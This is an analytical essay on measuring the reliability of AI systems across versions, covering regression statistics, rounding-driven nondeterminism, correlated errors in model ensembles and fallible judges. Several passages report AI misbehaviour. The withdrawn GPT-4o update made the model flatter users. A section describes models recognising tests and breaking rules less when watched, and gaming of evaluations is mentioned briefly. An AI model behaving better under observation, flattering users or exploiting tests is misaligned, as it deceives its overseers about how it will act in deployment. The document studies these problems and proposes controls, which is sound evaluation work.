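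Separating regression errors from chance requires repeated runs. If a model has a 90% chance of success on every question, testing the same version twice will make about 9% of questions look newly wrong and another 9% newly right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, performance improved on 11.0% of the questions and worsened on 10.3%. Those figures are probably too high, because the method applied the same margin of error to every question and counted a difference of two correct answers out of ten as a real change. A question with an unchanged 50% chance of success would cross that threshold about half the time.

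Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter test on three commercial OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a change only if it was statistically significant and moved the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. When they shuffled the version labels, this procedure found no false changes.

| Update | Test | Net change | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
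|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Reliability grew steadily over the three versions only on the knowledge test, where the error rate fell from 36.6% to 34.3% and then to 32.9%. In mathematics, the error rate fell from 54.3% to 47.0% and then rose to 51.1%. These rates of change are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which many results varied between runs and rejected tests that the models nearly always passed or failed.

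The size of the decline in following instructions depends on the oracle. It shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04 under looser scoring, which ignores small differences in format. A person reading the answers might notice no decline, while a program that needs an exact format would fail more often.

### Changes in a running service

An earlier dispute also centred on format. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. Cacioli recounts that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Chance can't explain a fall that large, because the same version gave a different answer only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

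The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test failed programs from the June version because they had formatting marks around the code, without checking whether the code was correct. They also pointed out that the first draft had tested only prime numbers, and that the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". The researchers then added composite numbers, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. The model's behaviour had certainly changed, which could have broken a customer's software, but the study was weak evidence that the model had become less capable.

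Customers can't always tell when such a change happens. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests that an unannounced change to the service was the cause. With so few runs, ordinary variation between answers is just as plausible.

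### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI reported the following week that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This had probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and launched the new version. By 27 April, users' reactions had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

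The case shows the risk of using customer ratings as the oracle. People often like being flattered, so a chart of thumbs-down ratings per thousand conversations could have shown reliability growth while the model was getting worse. The case also shows the value of reversible updates. Restoring an old version brings back its known errors, but its earlier failure record applies again if the users and the rest of the configuration are the same. OpenAI published no failure counts, so we can't calculate how much the update or its reversal changed the failure rate.

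### Models that allow for imperfect repair

Reliability engineers have several ways to drop the assumption that every repair works. An *imperfect-repair* model extends Goel-Okumoto by supposing that each failure leads to a repair that removes the fault with probability $p$ and introduces a new one with probability $q$. With $a$ initial faults and detection rate $b$, the failure intensity is

$$\lambda(t) = ab\,e^{-b(p-q)t}.$$

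In the earlier example, with 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per thousand calls, the intensity after 50,000 calls is 0.74 failures per thousand if every repair succeeds and none introduces a new fault. If every repair succeeds but three in five introduce a new fault, the intensity is 1.34. Failures become more frequent if $q$, the probability that a repair introduces a fault, exceeds $p$, the probability that it removes one.

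This curve is identical to the one for perfect repair of 250 faults with a detection rate of 0.008, so failure times alone can't show that repairs are introducing faults. Engineers would have to trace each failure to its fault and check whether that fault was present in the previous version. Such tracing is difficult for a neural network, because an error may not come from a separate fault.

A *change-point* model uses one failure rate before a certain date and another after it, and makes no assumption about individual repairs. It can estimate the date if the vendor doesn't announce its updates, but it can't show whether it was the software or its users that changed.

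If the version is known, analysts can include it as a covariate, with a separate multiplier for each version:

$$\lambda_v(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta_v}.$$

Here $\lambda_0(t)$ captures changes over time that affect every version, and $\beta_v$ is the effect of version $v$. If all customers switch on the same day, the two are impossible to separate. A vendor can avoid this by giving the new version to a random half of its customers first.

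The most cautious approach is to start a new process for each version and discard the old record. This fits Zhao's view that a reliability claim applies to only one frozen version of a service. But a service updated weekly would then need about 3,000 failure-free demands every week to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

Bayesian methods can reduce the testing a new version needs by carrying over evidence from the old one. But Littlewood, Zhao and two colleagues showed in 2020 that simply using the assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be better.

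To see why, suppose the old version is equally likely to fail once or ten times per 1,000 demands. The update changes nothing in the first case and reduces the rate to three per 1,000 in the second. The new version then passes 1,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who used the old beliefs would almost rule out the second case and expect 1.0 failures per 1,000 demands. The correct calculation gives 1.24, because a system that fails three times per 1,000 is more likely to pass all the tests than one that fails ten times, so passing them is weaker evidence against the second case.

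Evidence that anyone has applied these methods to successive versions of AI systems is thin.

| Method | Data needed | Use on vision, language or medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect repair | Failures traced to faults, and a check of each repair | Apparently none; the growth model for attacked image classifiers has no term for new faults |
| Change point | Dated failures and amount of use | Medical monitoring looks for changes, but apparently without fitting this model to failure rates |
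| Version as covariate | Version recorded for every failure and all use | Xu and Wu compare versions on benchmark answers; apparently no fit to failures in service |
| New process for each version | Enough judged demands for every version | HIP-LLM estimated the reliability of four language models separately |
| Evidence carried over | The old record and a justified belief about the change | Apparently none; the 2020 work concerns software in general |

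The largest gap in the evidence is for medical AI. Software updates are common, but no one seems to have published counts of patients whom an old version assessed correctly and a new one did not.

### When a system updates itself

Pan and colleagues propose recording every change as a repair and comparing failures before and after it. Their proposal also covers systems that change themselves, for example by retraining on their own experience. Each change the system keeps would get its own version number. Independent testers would check the new version, and a person would approve any change with serious consequences. Pan and colleagues recommend this caution because an update can damage abilities the system already had, and a higher score may mean that the system has learned to exploit the test.

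The before-and-after comparison works only if enough failures occur between updates. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update halved the failure rate, engineers need about 50 failures before it and 25 after it, over equal amounts of use. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and fails on one in 1,000, they would have to run each version for about seven weeks.

If the same agent updates itself every night, each version fails once on average. The chance of a day without a failure would then be 37% if the update had no effect and 61% if it halved the failure rate, so one day's record isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

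Engineers could fit a trend across many nightly versions instead. That would show whether the updates help on average, but a harmful update could go unnoticed among dozens of useful ones. They could also run each new version on 50,000 test tasks in parallel before releasing it. This takes less time but needs just as many tasks, and the tasks must be new to the system because it may have learned any it has already seen. Finally, they could release changes less often. Releasing fifty nightly changes together would leave enough time for one sound comparison, but if the result was bad, engineers would still have to find which change was responsible.

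## Where the comparison with hardware and conventional software breaks

Failed repairs are only one of the ways AI systems differ from both machines and conventional programs. Some of the other differences only complicate the statistics, but others can make a carefully measured failure rate wrong.

### Faults without a location

Musa and Ackerman define a software fault as the instructions that programmers must change to stop a failure from recurring. If a shop's program charges the wrong tax on gift cards, a programmer can find and correct the lines responsible. A neural network that mistakes some delivery vans for ambulances usually has no such lines. The weights that produce the mistake also produce many of the network's correct answers, so changing them may alter those answers as well as the mistake.

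Growth models can still be used to some extent, because Miller's account needs faults to have separate failure rates but not a location in the code. An analyst could define a fault as a group of similar inputs that fail together, such as photographs of vans at dusk. But these groups have no clear boundaries, so one analyst might count ten faults and another a thousand in the same network. The failure rate is the same however the inputs are grouped, but the number of remaining faults, which the Goel-Okumoto model estimates, is no longer meaningful.

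Much of an AI system is ordinary software, though, and the older idea of a fault works better for that part. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. No component seems to have failed by itself, but engineers can still remove outdated procedures from the collection and compare failures before and after.

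The conditions of use are also harder to state for AI systems. A phone that breaks under water hasn't failed in the engineering sense if its maker never claimed it was waterproof. Hong and colleagues argue that an AI algorithm's environment includes the one defined by its training data, so an object missing from those data is outside the intended conditions. The owner of an AI camera can't avoid such objects the way a phone's owner avoids water, because they have never seen the training data. If developers excused every error on unfamiliar inputs, they could report a failure rate far below what users experience. A useful claim has to state conditions that users can recognise, such as daylight or English text.

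### Where the randomness comes from

A conventional program with a defect normally fails every time it receives the same input in the same state. Zhao explains that its failures are uncertain because the assessor doesn't know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive next. Both uncertainties apply to language models too, but the same input can also produce different answers, because most services choose each word partly at random. Even when a service always takes the most probable word, rounding can change the answer, as it can in repeated runs of agents.

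The order of addition can change a total because each step is rounded. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.008. Starting with 1 and adding the two small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each total rounds back down.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of that sum, shows how such differences change a text. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

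Researchers tested four small open models with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and *batch size* (the number of requests a server handles together). Each model always output the most probable word. One model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, about what tossing a coin for each problem would produce. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 combinations. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation.

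In a public service, batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identifies this changing load as the main reason identical requests get different answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The remedy, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is to rewrite the calculations so that the order of addition doesn't depend on batch size.

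A failure probability still applies to a system whose answers vary randomly, because the formula for failure per demand already allows each demand its own chance of failure. Removing the randomness doesn't necessarily reduce failures. If a system has a 10% chance of failing on each of 100 questions, it averages ten failures, the same number as a deterministic system that always fails on the same ten. Engineers can reproduce every failure of the deterministic system, but users who repeat a question get the same wrong answer.

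*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic answers altogether. For testing, this view has some merit, because one repeatable answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling, or 32-bit calculation if testers can do only one run. For an analyst with field records, the main consequence is that server load becomes part of the configuration, so tests run under light load may not represent how the system behaves under heavy load.

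### What remains of the bathtub curve

Many kinds of equipment fail often when new, rarely in the middle of their lives and often again as parts wear out. Plotted against age, the risk of failure forms a *bathtub curve*, the sum of a falling hazard, a constant one and a rising one:

$$h(t) = h_{\text{early}}(t) + h_{\text{random}} + h_{\text{wear}}(t).$$

*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the bathtub curve to AI. It attributes early failures to design flaws and bad training data, random failures to unexpected inputs, and wear-out to new data that no longer resemble the training data.

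The comparison with hardware is weakest for wear, because a frozen model's weights do not degrade with use as a bearing does. Engineers can check this by rerunning the model on stored inputs from its first year. It will make the same errors as before, apart from small rounding effects. If the model now makes more errors on new inputs, then the inputs, the correct answers or the surrounding system must have changed.

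Drift can also cause failures at many sites at once, which wear rarely does. In a fleet of 100 lorries bought over ten years, few brakes wear out in the same week. But 100 hospitals that use one model could all get worse results in the week when a common scanner receives new software. Installing a fresh copy of the model wouldn't help, and comparing the hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem. The change may also be sudden, as it was in the veterans' risk model, so there may be no gradual rise in failures to warn of it.

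The post's examples show that the categories fit AI failures only loosely. It classifies an Uber test car's collision with a pedestrian in 2018 as a random failure and says that nobody had trained the system for jaywalking. If so, the car could have failed in the same way in many similar encounters, and only the timing of those encounters was random. Its example of wear-out is a video site whose recommendations narrow because users keep clicking on what it suggests. This is closer to real wear because the decline depends on use, although data accumulates rather than physical damage.

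The falling and flat parts of the bathtub curve may still describe a new version whose failures become rarer as engineers correct its prompts and tools. But each update can start another curve, and according to the post, several curves will probably overlap. To fit one, an analyst needs data from customers who adopted the same version on different dates. If failures rise for all of them on the same date, something in the world or the shared service has probably changed. If failures rise after each customer has used the version for a year, something local may be ageing, such as a document collection that nobody updates.

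### Backups that fail together

Engineers often guard against failure by using several systems and taking a majority vote. If three systems each err 10% of the time and do so independently, the majority is wrong when at least two err:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If three systems each err on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 2.8% of cases. If all three make identical errors, the vote errs on 10% of cases, the same as a single system.

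*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ all $N$ systems share one outcome, and otherwise they err independently. If each has error rate $\varepsilon$, and $B_N(\varepsilon)$ is the chance that a majority of $N$ independent systems err, then the vote errs with probability

$$\rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,B_N(\varepsilon).$$

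Under this assumption, $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two systems' errors.

| Correlation | Error of 3 systems | Error of 15 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.3% | 9.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding more systems cannot bring the error below 5%. This limit would be different for other patterns of dependence with the same correlation. The formula also overestimates the error on open-ended questions, because wrong answers may differ from one another and split the vote against the correct answer.

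Language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because question writers include tempting wrong options that would attract people too. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is a greater concern for anyone who wants to use one model as a backup for another.

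*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but majority voting provides no way to tell which one.

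The evidence from forecasting is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of the models' correlation may be unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all good forecasters miss in the same direction. The range for people also comes from other research, so it may not be comparable with the models' figure.

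Voting improves the reliability of LLM-generated code, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), combining three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and combining five raised it to 0.91. That is less than half the gain that independent programs would give. All twelve models benefited more from being paired with different models than with more copies of themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more favourable experiment, in which a vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that different vendор names are weak evidence that models fail independently, and advises engineers to measure the correlation again after every model update.

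Failures can be very strongly dependent when agents share a model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment of 18,000 tasks, scored by fixed rules, in which pairs of agents worked in sequence. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Each agent failed about 39% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, that share would have been only 24%. Some of the overlap could come from the second agent receiving bad work from the first. But using a different model for the second agent clearly reduced the association, so sharing a model matters too. It made no further detectable difference whether the second model came from another vendor.

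Such dependence can do harm or good, depending on the system's design. At the measured overlap, both agents fail on about 37% of tasks, compared with 15% if their failures were independent, so using the second agent as a backup gives much less protection than independence would. In a chain where both must succeed, the dependence helps, because they succeed together on about 59% of tasks instead of the 37% expected under independence.

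Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to guarantee a minimum success rate without assuming independence. In one of their examples, three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The tasks on which A and B both succeed and the tasks on which A and C both succeed all fall within A's 60%, so these two sets must overlap by at least $46.5 + 46.5 - 60 = 33$ percentage points. All three agents therefore succeed together on 33% to 46.5% of tasks.

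A standard statistical model fitted to the same figures gives 39%, which could be too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when such a model overstates reliability, collecting more data makes the problem worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number.

With more agents, a computer searches all combinations of success and failure that fit the test results, within their margins of error, and reports the lowest success rate for the whole pipeline. In a four-stage pipeline, results for single stages and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 25%, and adding results for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of task, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the tests. If testers can run the whole pipeline, counting its successes directly is simpler.

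Measuring how models' errors depend on each other can also improve the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

### When the judge is wrong

AI outputs usually need a judge, and if failures are rare, even a good judge can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a system fails on 1% of requests. The oracle catches 95% of those failures and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs. The recorded failure rate is then

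$$0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.03 = 0.0392,$$

or 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate. Only about a quarter of the flagged outputs are real failures.

If testers know how often the oracle errs, they can work backwards. Let $r$ be the recorded rate, $s$ the share of failures that the oracle catches and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The true rate is

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.0392 - 0.03}{0.95 - 0.03} = 0.01.$$

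The estimated failure rate is very sensitive to $f$. The same record gives a rate of 1.5% if the testers put $f$ at 2.5%, 0.5% if they put it at 3.5%, and a negative rate if they put it at 4%. To measure $f$ to within half a percentage point, people would have to check how the oracle treats about 4,500 good outputs. If they instead judged 4,500 randomly chosen outputs themselves, they would find about 45 failures and could place the failure rate between 0.7% and 1.3% without using the oracle.

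A better plan is to have the oracle sort the outputs and people make the final decisions. Out of 100,000 outputs, the oracle would flag about 3,900. People would review all of these and find about 950 real failures. They could then check 1,000 random outputs that the oracle had passed. If they found no failures, the overall failure rate would be between 0.95% and about 1.2%.

The correction also assumes that the oracle judges every system equally well. Kim and colleagues found that this assumption failed when they used one language model's answers to grade other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

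When the oracle that judges a system's outputs makes the same mistakes as the system, the result can look like reliability growth. Suppose two versions of a system both fail on 10% of requests, and the oracle wrongly flags 3% of good outputs from each. If the oracle catches 95% of the old version's failures but only 70% of the new one's, because the new version shares its mistakes, the recorded failure rate drops from 12.2% to 9.7%. Agreement among several judges does not protect against this because, as Zhao notes, they may share a bias. Only reference cases that experts have checked independently can reveal that bias.

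People also miss failures. Zhao cites research by Zhou and colleagues (2024) in which language models tuned to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of these errors, especially on hard questions.

A model's failure rate depends on whether failure is defined to include declining to answer. A model that answers 80 questions correctly, answers 5 incorrectly and declines 15 has a failure rate of 5% if declining doesn't count and 20% if it does. Pan and colleagues would count a justified refusal as reliable behaviour. They would also count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if it followed from invalid steps, which gives the judge much more to check.

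### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models may behave differently during a test without anyone having intended it. A light bulb burns the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, and conventional software normally behaves differently during a test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did to reduce its diesel engines' emissions during official tests. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish test prompts from real requests, and that some write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested.

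Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.2% of tasks that it identifies as tests. It correctly identifies 60% of the tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The two rates are then

$$\text{in testing: } 0.6 \times 0.2\% + 0.4 \times 2\% = 0.92\%,$$

$$\text{in use: } 0.05 \times 0.2\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 1.91\%.$$

Running more tests would make the failure rate measured in testing more precise, but no closer to the rate in deployment. Testing could also overstate the deployment rate, because an agent that treats its surroundings as a simulation might take a risk that it would avoid on a real system.

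Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters more for some kinds of failure than others. A model that can't do a piece of arithmetic will fail either way. Recognition is more likely to affect rule-breaking, flattery and other behaviour that the model can vary.

If a system can recognize that it is being tested, the tests don't match its operational profile, because they contain clues that real requests don't and the outcome depends on those clues. For a system that only answers questions, a good remedy is to judge a random sample of its past answers to real requests. Agents are harder to assess this way because testers can't let an agent delete a customer's real files to see whether it will, and a realistic substitute may still contain clues that it is a test.

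### One meaning of reliability, and the case against a single rate

Zhao concludes from these difficulties that AI needs "more careful modelling, not a different meaning of reliability". He compares a coin toss, safety software, an image classifier, a self-driving car and a language-model service on ten points, including the unit of use, the oracle and the dependence between outcomes. None of the problems is unique to language models, but many of them arise together in an interactive service. Pan and colleagues similarly keep the established methods and change only what terms such as "repair" and "exposure" refer to.

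There is still a strong case against relying on one rate, partly because failures differ in cost. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost £10 and one costs £1 million. The average cost is about £1,010, but a record of 100 failures has a 90% chance of containing only £10 failures, which would lead an operator to estimate the average at £10.

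The same failure rate can also describe very different services. A 1% rate could mean scattered errors that staff catch one by one, or it could mean that every hospital using the model gets wrong results for nearly four days a year. The rate is also a poor guide to the risk from deliberate attacks. If one phrasing in ten million makes a chatbot reveal private data, ordinary customers will almost never use it, but an attacker who discovers it can use it repeatedly.

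Zhao accepts much of this. He treats safety and security as separate questions and says a low average failure probability doesn't establish either. He recommends adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning to account for attackers, who adapt to a system's defences.

So the objections defeat a single failure rate reported on its own, which neither Zhao nor Pan and colleagues defend. They are much weaker against a set of rates for stated users and severity levels, with uncertainty estimates that account for dependence. They still apply fully where nobody can estimate the rate, as with rare catastrophes, or where an adversary supplies the inputs.

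For such cases, Pan and colleagues propose limiting the effects of a failure through narrow permissions, reversible actions, human confirmation and a check, which the agent can't switch off, on every outside action. Engineers can often measure how well these controls work even when they can't measure the agent's behaviour. For example, they could submit 3,000 varied forbidden actions to the permission check and count how many get through, without knowing how often the agent would attempt one.
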